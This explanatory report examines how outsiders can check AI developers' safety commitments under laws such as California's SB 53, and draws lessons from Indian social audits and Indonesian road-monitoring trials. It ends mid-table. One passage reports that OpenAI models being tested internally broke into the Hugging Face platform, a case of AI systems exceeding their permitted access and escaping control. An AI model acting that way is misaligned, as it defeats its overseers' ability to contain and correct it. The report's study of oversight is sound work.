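# Community checks on AI developers' safety claims: what social audits teach

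## Safety commitments, social audits and what counts as a check

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety commitments, which are promises about how they will handle the models' dangers. These cover tests before release, protection against theft, limits on what a product will help its users do, and what the company will tell the public. Most of this conduct takes place inside the company, so users, journalists and academic researchers have to judge from the product and some documents whether the company kept its word.

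Workers on rural public works in India faced a version of this problem in the early 1990s. Officials held the records of wages paid, while the workers knew what they had received. The workers developed a method for comparing the two, called the social audit. It has been used for three decades, whereas checks on AI companies are only a few years old.

### Frameworks and system cards

Companies make most of their safety promises in two kinds of document. In a safety framework, a company sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what it will do if a model acquires them. In a system card, published with a particular model, the company reports the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. Readers can compare the company's plan with its own account of carrying it out.

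METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a framework in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish frameworks, four more joined later, and twelve frameworks were public by December 2025.

The rules in these frameworks take an if-then form. For example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches a further threshold, "Critical", also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Some other companies promise less. Only nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, and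 eight contain conditions for halting development.

Companies also rewrite these documents. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was revising its safety rules in August 2026. A checker therefore has to find out which version applied on the day of a release.

### Four kinds of promise

Companies' commitments fall into four kinds, depending on what would prove that a company broke them. The proof needed also largely determines who can check.

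Some commitments are promises to publish something, so anyone can check for a breach by looking for the document. The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, and according to METR's figures, at least eight of the twenty had not done so by December 2025.

Other commitments are to follow a procedure. Magic, a company that develops coding models, committed to building detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before it deployed frontier coding models. Dated test records would show whether it did, but Magic holds those records. An outsider may notice that a system card omits a promised test, which is a reason to ask questions, but the company may have run the test without reporting it. A company may also report a test that it ran badly.

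A promise can also concern how the released model behaves. OpenAI's framework requires anything past the High threshold to have "robust and effective safeguards" before deployment. A tester with an ordinary account can look for evidence by trying to get the model to produce what the safeguards should block. One success in a thousand attempts would show that a safeguard can fail, but not whether it is still "effective", because OpenAI does not specify an acceptable failure rate in that requirement.

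Companies also promise to secure or restrain their internal work. Meta has committed to stop developing a model that reaches its critical risk threshold if it cannot mitigate the danger. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from a November 2026 lawsuit, alleges that OpenAI gave the public a looser assurance, that it ran its experimental testing under strict control and constant oversight. Outsiders see almost nothing of such work, so they learn of a breach from an employee, an evaluator the company has let in, or whoever gets hurt. According to the complaint, even OpenAI, by its own account, learned of its failure from the victim.

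Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%; the median was 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, and the graders assessed only what companies had written, so a low score doesn't prove bad conduct. A more useful finding for checkers is that most of the companies qualify major steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate". Checkers can't show that a company has broken a promise worded this way.

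### What the laws require, and who may check

In the United States, safety frameworks were voluntary until January 2026, when California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. These developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and must post any material change within 30 days, with a justification. With each new model, they must publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card containing this information is enough.

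The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. It defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps to create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without human supervision, or escapes control.

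Within that outline, the company decides most of what its framework commits it to. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said the Act requires little. A company must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it, in his summary. The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaching the Act, which OpenAI denies.

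Outsiders have a small role in enforcement. Anyone can read what a company publishes, but the company may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Anyone may also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Office must review developers' reports, which are due within 15 days of discovery, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public.

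Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and so are the summaries of internal risk assessments that large developers send to the Office, every three months by default. A citizen who reports an incident has no right to see how the company described it. From January 2027 the Office will give the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated account each year. Only the Attorney General may sue over violations, for up to $1 million each. Separate provisions protect employees who report dangers.

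Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, think this can amount to verification. They write that the law trusts companies to design their own risk practices and "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) disagrees. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), ARI finds no systematic way to verify compliance and expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text of the Act better supports ARI's view. The state receives documents and can go to court over them, but the Act does not require inspections or audits.

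The definition of an incident leaves another gap. Loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the model), ordinarily counts as an incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Constantin reported that no disclosure rule applied when OpenAI models being tested internally broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI has since asked California to extend the Act to models still in training.

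California has begun to add some of what is missing. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) covers two bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 requires a register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Newsom also ordered state agencies that month to develop AI safety regulations, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

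New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies much of SB 53. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, lists the differences. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Citizens cannot sue, nor can they obtain the incident reports under the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The new office opened registration for developers on 10 November 2026. A week later, the state's Attorney General announced a dedicated enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

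Illinois has gone furthest on independent audits, where SB 53 is weakest. Its law, SB 315, requires an independent third party to audit safety practices every year, as Edinger (2026) explained in *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* while the bill awaited signature. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026).

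In the European Union, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Stelling and colleagues note that signatories must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. One measure in the code, which METR quotes, requires them to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The regulator is the main checker. The Act's original timetable gave the European Commission, which houses the AI Office, power to enforce these duties from August 2026.

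*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the American laws, along with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, as signs of an emerging consensus on published frameworks. John Bailey defends that approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). He argues that technology changes faster than detailed rules can, and calls mandated transparency the right starting point. His argument is reasonable, but it depends on somebody reading what the companies disclose and being able to tell when it is wrong.

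### Two things called a social audit

"Social audit" has two largely unrelated meanings. In the participatory sense, the people affected by a programme compare official records with what happened and present the differences in public. *Auditing by the People* (Dey, Kidambi and Pande, 2024) traces the practice to Rajasthan in the early 1990s, where a campaign for minimum wages held open village forums, called *jan sunwai* (public hearings), and compared workers' testimony with government records.

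The three authors took part in that movement. They distinguish public audits, which campaigns run on their own, from the official social audits that Indian law has required in the rural jobs programme since 2005. They acknowledge that officials often ignore the findings of public audits when no part of government backs them, and that poor organisations struggle to run these audits on a large scale.

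In the garment trade and other export industries, a social audit, more clearly called a factory audit, is a commercial inspection of working conditions. An auditor visits a factory, checks wage and hours records and fire exits, interviews some workers and writes a report for the client. The factory or its buyer usually pays, and the workers may never see the report.

A participatory audit relies on people who know what they received and have a reason to say so publicly, whereas a factory audit relies on a professional working for a client. Illinois's yearly AI audits will resemble factory audits if developers choose and pay their auditors. A participatory audit of an AI company is harder to picture, because workers know from their wage packets what they were paid, but chatbot users can't tell from their own experience if the company tested whether the model would help with weapons.

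### Detection rates and deterrence

Every check finds some violations and misses others. The share it finds is its detection rate:

detection rate = violations found ÷ violations that exist

A checker's detection rate is the number of broken promises it finds divided by the number that exist. The first number is in the checker's own report, but the second is hard to establish. Suppose a watchdog group reads all 50 system cards that companies issue in a year and finds 6 broken promises. Its detection rate was 75% if there were 8 in all, but 10% if there were 60, and the group can't tell which from its findings alone.

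Suppose the group finds 9 breaches the next year. Companies may have behaved worse, or the group may have become better at reading the cards, and the count alone does not show which. Dividing by the number of cards does not help, because a rate of 6 breaches in 50 cards still leaves out every breach that nobody noticed.

Researchers estimate the bottom number with a back-check, in which a second, independent inspector repeats the inspection. If the second inspector finds 20 violations and the first reported 5 of them, the first inspector's detection rate is roughly 5 ÷ 20, or 25%. The estimate holds even if the second inspector misses some violations, provided that those missed by one inspector are no harder than average for the other to find. If the same well-hidden violations escape both, the true rate is lower than the estimate. Researchers also have to subtract any mistaken findings from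 the top number.

Promises to publish are easy to back-check, because anyone can list the documents that are due and look for them. Back-checking promises about internal work would take a second party with access to the company.

Detection alone costs a company nothing. If the company weighs only money, what matters is the expected penalty for a breach:

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of a sanction once detected × size of the sanction

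Suppose a developer can save $100,000 by skipping a test that it promised to run. Outside checkers catch 90% of such breaches, but the state imposes a fine in only 2% of the cases they catch. The fine is $1 million, the most that SB 53 allows for one violation. The expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.02 × $1,000,000, or $18,000, which is less than the developer saves by skipping the test. Even perfect detection would raise the expected penalty only to $20,000. If checkers instead caught 30% of breaches and the state fined half of the companies caught, the expected penalty would be 0.3 × 0.5 × $1,000,000, or $150,000, and the developer would run the test.

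Real companies have more to lose than fines. Customers may leave, staff may resign, and an executive may find it worse to answer for a broken promise in front of the people it affected than to face a modest penalty. None of these sanctions needs a court. The legal penalty is small by comparison. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a single maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest company they cover.

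## India's rural jobs programme: villagers audit the official record

### From a village reading to a national law

The social audit grew out of a wage campaign by villagers in Rajasthan, a state in north-western India, who worked on drought relief and other public projects. When they demanded the minimum wage, local officials dismissed them as lazy liars. The Mazdoor Kisan Shakti Sangathan (MKSS), a collective of workers and peasants, tried petitions, protests and hunger strikes. Pande (2022) explains in *State-led Social Audits* that its members needed to see the records and to have a place to question them openly.

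They got both partly by luck. In December 1994 a newly recruited official arrived in the village of Kot Kirana with all its public works records. No law obliged him to bring them, but he admired one of MKSS's founders and wanted to settle the villagers' complaints. He handed the papers to the activists, who read them aloud. The villagers laughed and began to correct the records. Some of the people listed had died or left the village. The files held bills and receipts for the doors and windows of a building just behind the activists, but its door and window openings were empty.

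The villagers needed no training in accounts to do this, because the records described things they had seen or done themselves.

Within two months MKSS held five such public hearings, and village-level officials began to organise against them. By the fourth, at Jawaja, officials across Ajmer district had gone on strike rather than disclose what they had spent. They said they would cooperate only with a government audit, and they sat in protest outside the office of the senior official who had ordered disclosure. Villagers from seven village councils still testified at Jawaja. Elsewhere, elected village heads offered people money and alcohol to keep quiet, but they could not bribe an entire village, and alcohol did not win over the women, who made up nearly half the workforce.

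In 2000 Rajasthan wrote social audits into its law on village government. Three official audits followed, and they went badly. The state government's endorsement did not make it safe for villagers to speak. MKSS activists who had come to help remembered one audit as a "complete washout", where threats kept villagers from testifying. At another, tribal villagers spoke against upper-caste village heads only because activists had slipped away from the officials the night before to encourage them.

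After the Congress Party won the 2004 election, its president, Sonia Gandhi, appointed several activists to an advisory council, including Aruna Roy, a co-founder of MKSS. They and their allies outside government pressed for laws guaranteeing the right to information and the right to work. The national employment guarantee act of 2005, known as MGNREGA, gave every rural household the right to up to 100 days of paid manual work a year, starting within 14 days of a request. It also required each village council to hold a social audit every six months, but most states ignored this requirement.

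### An Andhra Pradesh audit, step by step

The southern state of Andhra Pradesh took social audits seriously. Its chief minister had campaigned against corruption, and a senior civil servant who admired the Rajasthan hearings persuaded him to back the audits. The state began them in 2006, with a former MKSS activist as adviser, and in 2009 moved them to a separate agency, the Society for Social Audit, Accountability and Transparency. The agency bypassed the village councils, which officials thought too weak and too open to political interference. When the state split in 2014, the new state of Telangana got its own agency.

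According to *Social Audits and MGNREGA Delivery* (Afridi and Iversen, 2014), an audit begins when the agency writes to a subdistrict office to request unrestricted access to the project files under the right to information law. The most important files are the muster rolls, the worksite logs that list who worked and when.

State and district auditors then travel to the subdistrict and recruit village auditors, who live there and work on the programme. The agency has deliberately chosen young people from Dalit families, who are at the bottom of the caste order. The village auditors attend a two-day workshop, where they learn the programme's rules, how to conduct an audit and how to obtain information under the law.

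Over the next week or so, the teams cover every village council in the subdistrict. They take the muster rolls from door to door and ask the people listed whether they did the work and received the wage. If a roll credits a labourer with twelve days and she remembers working six, the auditors enter the difference on a standard form and support it with a sworn statement. If a name belongs to someone who died years ago, they have found a ghost worker, whose wages somebody else collected. The auditors are supposed to check every name, though Afridi and Iversen suspect that they don't always do so.

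To check materials, the auditors have to visit the worksite and compare the engineers' measurement books and the suppliers' bills with the actual road or pond. Anyone can see when a pond is missing, but it is much harder to tell whether a contractor delivered sixty loads of gravel or forty.

When the teams have finished, the agency holds a public hearing for the whole subdistrict. The officials who run the programme must attend, and workers, elected representatives and the postmaster usually come too. Someone reads out each complaint, the workers confirm or correct it, and the accused official may answer. Some complaints are settled at the hearing. At one hearing Pande describes, the presiding officer asked the local postman about the commission he charged for handing workers their wages, and the postman gave the cash back.

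The presiding officer then writes a decision report naming who was responsible for each confirmed complaint. Since 2010, copies have gone to a vigilance office in the rural development department, which reports what action it has taken.

The door-to-door stage makes the hearing safer for workers than the early hearings in Rajasthan were. A worker has already told the auditors her story at home, and they have combined it with other people's accounts, so she does not have to be the first to accuse an official in public. The drawback is that the state controls the process. Some activists complained that the Andhra Pradesh audits shut out village councils and focused too much on money. The audits were cheap, though, costing between 0.5% and 1% of the programme's spending.

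### What villagers catch and what they miss

Afridi and Iversen used the original audit reports to study what this procedure uncovered. They picked 100 subdistricts at random from eight districts of Andhra Pradesh, took three village councils in each, and followed these 300 through up to three rounds of audits between 2006 and 2010, for a total of 711 audits. The average audit produced about six confirmed complaints.

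Labour complaints made up 87% of the total. They covered unpaid or late wages, refusals of work, ghost workers and bribes. Most of the rest concerned materials: projects that did not exist, shoddy goods, inflated payments and missing records. Materials complaints involved more money, about 28,800 rupees on average, compared with 10,300 for labour complaints.

In the first round, villagers filed 80% of the labour complaints, and roughly half of those concerned well-hidden abuses such as ghost workers. Audit teams filed 80% of the materials complaints. Afridi and Iversen attribute this split to what villagers stood to lose and what they could know. A labourer whose wages don't arrive loses her own money and knows it at once. If a contractor overcharges for cement, the loss is spread thinly across the village, and she would need to know quantities and prices to spot it. Olken (2005), in *Monitoring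 Corruption*, found a similar limit on Indonesian road projects, where grass-roots participation reduced only missing wages.

Villagers got better at auditing. By the third round, 60% of their materials complaints concerned the types that Afridi and Iversen class as hard to detect.

The audits do not seem to have deterred officials from abusing the programme. Deterrence should have reduced the easily detected abuses from one round to the next, but they did not decline. The number of labour complaints did not change significantly once Afridi and Iversen had allowed for differences between subdistricts and for trends over time. Materials complaints rose to about three times their first-round level in the second round and about four times in the third, mostly because of bribes and missing records. The only encouraging sign was a fall in the average sum in a labour complaint between the second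 and third rounds, but the statistical evidence for this is weak.

Afridi and Iversen conclude that officials learned what the auditors could see and moved their theft to where it was harder to spot. That is plausible, but the figures would look much the same if the auditors had become better at reading invoices. The calculations adjust for improvement common to all places in a given year, but they can't fully adjust for a team learning more each time it returned to the same subdistrict.

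The study also cannot give a detection rate, because nobody rechecked the audits. Afridi and Iversen acknowledge that they had no independent measure of fraud. They add that the complaints probably understate the true number, because some villagers may have been too frightened to speak.

Their comparison also starts with the first audit, so it shows that a second and third audit added little deterrence but can't show what effect the first one had.

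### A high count can mean a thorough search

Without detection rates, people tend to compare states by the number of cases their auditors report, which can give absurd results. Sowmya Kidambi, who ran the audit agency in Andhra Pradesh and later Telangana, gives the rural development ministry's figures for 2025–26 in BehanBox's *Inside The Radical Promise Of Social Audits Under MGNREGA*. Auditors reported 337,773 cases of misappropriation in Tamil Nadu, 264,546 in Andhra Pradesh and 169,719 in Telangana. They reported 93 in Gujarat, 125 in Haryana and 1,651 in Rajasthan, where MKSS invented the method.

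Tamil Nadu runs a bigger jobs programme than Gujarat, but the difference in size is too small to explain why its count is 3,600 times higher. Kidambi says many of the low-count states either held no audits or let local politicians compromise them, which the ministry privately admits. Kidambi ran one of the high-count units for 13 years and so is not a neutral source, but it is difficult to think of another explanation for a gap this wide.

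The ministry's figures may be running totals rather than counts for a single year. Kidambi gives 138,807 cases for Karnataka in 2025–26, whereas the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), India's national auditor, found 79,284 in the five years to March 2024. If so, the contrast between states would remain, since all the figures come from the same table.

Issue counts also vary over time within a state. According to the CAG's *Monitoring, Social Audit and Grievance Redressal*, auditors in Karnataka raised between four and five issues per audit in 2019–20 and more than 21 in 2023–24. Over the same period the state went from two rounds of audits a year to one, so each later audit may have covered twice as much work. That would explain only part of the almost fivefold rise.

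Kerala's auditors reported 70 cases of misappropriation in 2021–22 and 3,939 two years later, according to the CAG's *Monitoring, Grievance redressal and Social Audit*. They held nearly four times as many audits in the later year, which explains only part of the rise. The state government said auditors had often recorded ordinary rule-breaking as misappropriation. The number of reported cases therefore depends on how auditors classify what they find as well as how much they examine.

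Telangana had something closer to a back-check in 2022, when the central government sent more than 20 inspection teams to the state, often with a day's notice. The teams chose which villages and works to visit. According to Kidambi, the former head of the audit agency, they found few anomalies, all of which the social auditors had already reported. This suggests a high detection rate, at least for the kinds of fraud that a visiting team can see. The evidence would be stronger if the account came from someone else and the ministry had published the two sets of findings side by side.

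Kidambi also accuses the ministry of closely scrutinising states that audited well and threatening their funding, while states that reported almost nothing kept receiving money with few conditions. If that is right, a state government is better off not using its auditors.

### A randomised trial in Bihar

In *Accountability at a Cost*, Moore and Pande report on a randomised trial that compared villages with and without audits. (This is the economist Rohini Pande, not Suchi Pande, who wrote the history of the hearings.) The trial took place in one of India's poorest states, apparently Bihar, judging by *Do At-Scale Social Audits Improve Service Delivery of a Large Public Works* (2021), a plan for what seems to be the same experiment.

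Bihar's audit agency wanted to expand its audits in 2019–20 but could not reach every village council, so the researchers randomly assigned 2,178 councils to receive an audit and 1,259 to go without. Because the assignment was random, a later difference between the two groups is good evidence of what the audits did. The agency audited only 873 of the 2,178, or 40%, so a plain comparison of the groups would understate the effect of an audit that took place.

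The auditors were mostly women from village self-help groups. They spent seven days checking workers and worksites and presented their findings at a village meeting on the eighth.

Official records showed that days of paid work fell once the audits began and stayed lower for months. Officials might have stopped inventing workers or stopped giving real people jobs. To find out which, the researchers planned to survey 274 village councils. They would take names from the official rolls, find those people and ask whether they had done the work listed. They would also interview people from the voter rolls, in case some had worked without appearing in the records. In the trial's registry entry, Moore (2021) expected about 5,480 interviews.

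A survey like this provides a measure of fraud that does not depend on the auditors, which the Andhra Pradesh study lacked. The trial's plan cites earlier research that compared official figures for the jobs programme with national household surveys and estimated leakage at between 42% and 56%.

Both explanations were true. The audits reduced corruption, which in the jobs programme mainly meant wages claimed for villagers who had not worked. But the share of people taking part also fell by more than 50% in the audited communities. Those who still got work received about as much as before.

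The audits also covered a national housing scheme, which pays poor families to build a home. Local leaders had been demanding kickbacks from these families. The kickbacks fell by 28%, and the families kept 7% more of their money.

The researchers had anticipated two reasons why honest work might shrink. Officials might make less effort to open worksites once stealing from them became risky, or villagers might lose interest in the programme after hearing how much fraud it contained. The published summary does not show which happened. Officials are the more natural suspects, because a worksite that never opens cannot be audited, but this is a guess. An auditor who counted only ghost workers would have reported a success in places where half the participants had lost their work.

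The Bihar and Andhra Pradesh results are compatible. In Bihar, Moore and Pande compared audited villages with unaudited ones, while in Andhra Pradesh, Afridi and Iversen compared later audits with earlier ones. Audits may well frighten officials at first, then stop frightening them once they have seen what happens afterwards.

### Missing records, threats and violence

Officials can block an audit by withholding records. In the early years in Andhra Pradesh, staff pretended they had lost the records or kept the audit team waiting until it gave up. The auditors raised this at a monthly meeting with the head of the rural development department, who ordered that anyone who failed to produce records within 48 hours of the auditors' arrival would face suspension. Kidambi, who was at the meeting, says officials began handing over records immediately, but adds that such orders work only when somebody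 follows them up.

In Karnataka, programme staff were supposed to supply all records at least 15 days before the village assembly met. The CAG found that between 2019 and 2024, auditors could not verify 48% of the spending they were meant to check, some 83 billion rupees, because they did not get the records. If fraud were spread evenly and the auditors caught every case in the records they saw, they would still find only 52% of it. The share would be lower if officials chose which records to withhold, since they would presumably withhold those with the worst fraud.

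Some people went further than hiding files. The brother of a serving minister once had an auditor thrown into a jeep, driven to his house and told to stop the audit and leave. On the way, the auditor secretly phoned his director, Kidambi, who listened to the threats. Kidambi told the district's senior official to expect a police complaint for abduction unless the man was freed at once. The auditor was lucky that his director could call such a senior official and be taken seriously. The official passed the warning on to the minister and pointed out how bad it would look for the party. The auditor went back to the village to finish his work.

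It is harder to say how often citizens suffer reprisals for taking part in audits. The best evidence comes from *Citizen Oversight and India's Right to Work Program*, for which Pande and Dubbudu (2017) surveyed the mid-level staff running Telangana's audits and got answers from 305 of about 340. When asked whether they knew of such cases, 55% of those who replied said reprisals happened occasionally, 3% said almost every time, 30% said rarely, and 9% said not at all.

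Pande and Dubbudu learned afterwards that the Telugu word they had used for reprisals, *dhadhi*, means a physical attack, so these figures leave out threats, lost work and other pressure. But the answers are impressions, and they do not mean that 58% of audits led to violence. An auditor who knew of one notorious beating could reasonably have answered "occasionally".

Participants in the early Rajasthan hearings told Suchi Pande that nobody had physically harmed them, though verbal threats were common. MKSS had a strong local following and recruited supporters in each village to warn of trouble. It also filmed its hearings and told the police about them. Pande thinks the same hearings would have been far more dangerous in Bihar or Uttar Pradesh, where violent reprisals were notorious.

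People who request official records on their own have fared worse. Pande and Dubbudu point to a rising number of assaults on, and murders of, right to information activists in India, but report no killings of social auditors. An auditor in Telangana at least has a team, an identity card and the backing of a state agency, which a lone activist lacks.

Telangana's auditors asked for better protection, including security and insurance. By February 2017 the state government had agreed to the insurance, which helps injured auditors pay their hospital bills but does little to deter attacks.

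A witness may also have to incriminate himself. One Dalit village head in Rajasthan asked MKSS to audit his own council. Upper-caste villagers had made him stand for election and then forced him to sign financial papers, so the documents would show him as the embezzler. He preferred the risk of prison to further humiliation. Investigators who treat everyone who signed a false record as a culprit will rarely get help from people like him.

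### After the hearing

The Andhra Pradesh audits found much more stolen money than the state recovered. Afridi and Iversen collected official figures for all audits in their eight districts from 2006 to 2013. Auditors had reported 107,387 irregularities worth about 722 million rupees, and the state had recovered 12.8% of the money. Medak district had recovered 35% and Warangal 3%, so a higher overall rate was possible. Fewer than 1% of the cases ended in dismissal or criminal action.

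The average labour complaint in the study involved about 10,300 rupees. At the average recovery rate, an official caught taking that amount would pay back about 1,300 and keep 9,000, with less than a 1% chance of losing the job or facing prosecution. Stealing would therefore be profitable even if audits detected every theft. Shame may have deterred the field assistants who took the blame for most labour fraud, since they lived in the villages and faced their neighbours at the hearing, but senior officials usually lived elsewhere.

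The people responsible for acting on audit findings had little reason to do so. In Telangana, auditors report fraud and a separate vigilance office is supposed to pursue it. According to Pande and Dubbudu, that office lacked staff, powers and independence from the department it investigated. The post of chief vigilance officer was vacant for six months in 2009–10 and for a year in 2012–13. Fewer than 5% of the officials the office investigated for fraud lost their posts or were suspended. When Pande and Dubbudu asked auditors to name the biggest obstacle to their work, a third cited the failure to recover the money, which was the most common answer.

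Surprisingly, about two thirds of those same auditors thought that more than half of their audits in the previous year had helped to deter corruption. Pande and Dubbudu warn that people tend to overrate the importance of their own jobs. They also object that Afridi and Iversen blamed social audits for the failures of other offices. The audits don't deserve that blame, but an official deciding whether to steal cares about the result of the whole process and will not be deterred by an audit that has no consequences.

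From 2021 to 2024, auditors in Kerala reported misappropriation worth 44.9 million rupees. Officials reviewed the cases, decided that only 6.9 million was recoverable, and recovered nearly all of that. The state can therefore claim a recovery rate of more than 99%, but a villager who had heard the original findings read out would calculate 15%. The CAG reports the government's explanation that many cases were not misappropriation. That is surely true of some, but the officials who decided which ones belonged to the administration under audit, and nobody independent seems to have checked their decisions.

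Karnataka has not got as far as arguing about recoverable sums. The law allows six months for follow-up after an audit. This was the position in November 2024, according to the CAG:

| Year | Audits held, as a share of those due | Issues reported | Share still awaiting action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 99% | 53,099 | 55% |
| 2020–21 | 74% | 36,599 | 62% |
| 2021–22 | 50% | 90,087 | 73% |
| 2022–23 | 50% | 64,573 | 77% |
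| 2023–24 | 43% | 111,035 | 86% |

More than half of the issues from 2019–20 were still open after four years, and the state had closed fewer than 9% of all the issues raised since then. It had never set up the vigilance cell that was supposed to pursue them.

Audits have done better with individual grievances, such as a missing job card or a week's unpaid wages. Telangana's auditors recorded 45,448 of these in the year to November 2016, and the audit process resolved 32%. Officials find it easier to pay a worker what she is owed than to punish a colleague, and for many workers the payment probably matters more.

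Publicity may push officials to act when testimony does not. *Democratizing Bureaucracy* reports survey experiments with officials from nearly every administrative block in Jharkhand, another poor state. Testimony from citizens made the officials pay more attention but did not lead to action, while the threat of exposure on social media made them more willing to act. Survey answers are weak evidence of how officials behave at work, but the result fits the case of the abducted auditor, whom the minister's family released when the abduction threatened to embarrass the party.

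Devesh Kapur, a political scientist who commented on Afridi and Iversen's paper, wonders whether social audits will strengthen a weak state or merely let it stay weak. South Korea and Taiwan ran effective poverty programmes without them, because their ordinary administration worked. Kapur sees the audits as one of several ways to bypass a state whose administration doesn't work. The recovery figures lend his worry some support, since the audits still depend on the ordinary administration to act on their findings.

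### Who pays the auditors

The central government pays for social audits, and it has often paid late or not at all. In 2012 it set aside up to 1% of the programme's spending for them. The ceiling later fell to 0.5%, and states received less than that. Between 2019 and 2024 Karnataka's audit unit got 62% less than it was entitled to, and Kerala's 54% less. Kidambi reports that in some years units received nothing, and that the ministry did not answer repeated letters about the delays.

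Karnataka's unit filled part of the gap with 230 million rupees in advances from the office that runs the jobs programme, whose work it audits. It also cut back its own work, which is the main reason its coverage fell from 99% of the required audits in 2019–20 to 43% four years later. Kerala raised its coverage from 22% to 99% over the same period, despite receiving less than half the money it was due. So a shortage of funds does not have to stop audits, although Kerala has far fewer village councils to cover.

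The shortage also affects auditors in the villages, many of whom come from labouring families and cannot wait months for their daily wages. A new government payment system has made this worse, because units can no longer give their staff cash advances. Auditors must pay for their own travel and food and claim the money back, which can take three months or more. Kidambi expects many to accept meals and transport instead from the officials whose records they are inspecting.

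Governments can also weaken a unit through its leadership. Karnataka's rules called for the director to be a retired senior civil servant, who would have no career to protect. In 2023 the state instead appointed two serving officers, one after the other, without first advertising the post, and neither stayed a year. The state told the CAG it wanted them to put the unit's administration in order. Kidambi says most states have resisted appointing independent, experienced directors, and that some units also lack a functioning board to protect them from the department they audit.

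The government has replaced MGNREGA with a new law, the Viksit Bharat Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin), which in Kidambi's view removes or weakens several of the old Act's progressive provisions. The new law keeps social audits. Kidambi has heard informally that the ministry may pay their full cost and raise the allocation from 0.5% to 1%, the 2012 level. If the states have to contribute, each audit unit will depend for part of its budget on the state government whose work it examines.

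## Village roads in Indonesia and clinics in Uganda: randomised trials of community monitoring

Afridi and Iversen could not say what share of the theft in Andhra Pradesh the social audits caught, because nobody had measured the theft itself. In Indonesia, the economist Benjamin Olken dug holes in village roads to measure theft from the road projects.

### Measuring theft from a village road

In 2003, each of 608 villages on the island of Java was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A national programme gave a typical village about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget. An elected team in each village bought the materials, hired the workers and had to explain its spending at three public accountability meetings. The team could steal by getting suppliers to put false prices or quantities on receipts. It could also persuade villagers to work for free and then bill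 the project for their wages.

Once the teams had finished, Olken sent engineers, unannounced, to estimate what each road had really cost. They dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random points along each road, measured the materials in them and scaled up to the whole road. Surveyors collected prices from suppliers and builders in other nearby villages, and asked workers what wages they had received.

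Even an honest road loses some material, because sand blows off trucks and engineers can't scoop every grain out of a hole. Olken therefore had four short test roads built, with every load measured in advance, and sent engineers to examine them in the same way. This told him how much normally disappears, and he allowed for it. He then calculated:

missing spending = log(reported cost) − log(estimated cost)

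If the team reported spending $10,000 on a road and the engineers valued it at $7,900, the road scores about 0.24, which Olken interprets as roughly 24% missing. The average score was also about 0.24. The exact average depends on the four test roads, so differences between villages are more reliable.

### Audits, invitations and comment forms

Before construction began, Olken randomly chose 283 of the villages to learn that the government's audit agency would definitely audit their project. The others kept their usual chance of an audit, about 4%. The auditors would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting.

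He also tried to get more villagers involved. In about a third of the villages, helpers distributed 300 or 500 invitations to each accountability meeting. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend a meeting without an invitation, so a village head can fill the room with supporters by inviting only them. In another third, helpers included an anonymous comment form with each invitation. Villagers returned the forms to a sealed box, and a research staff member read out a summary at the meeting.

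| What Olken changed | Missing without it | Missing with it |
|---|---|---|
| Certain government audit | 27.7% | 19.2% |
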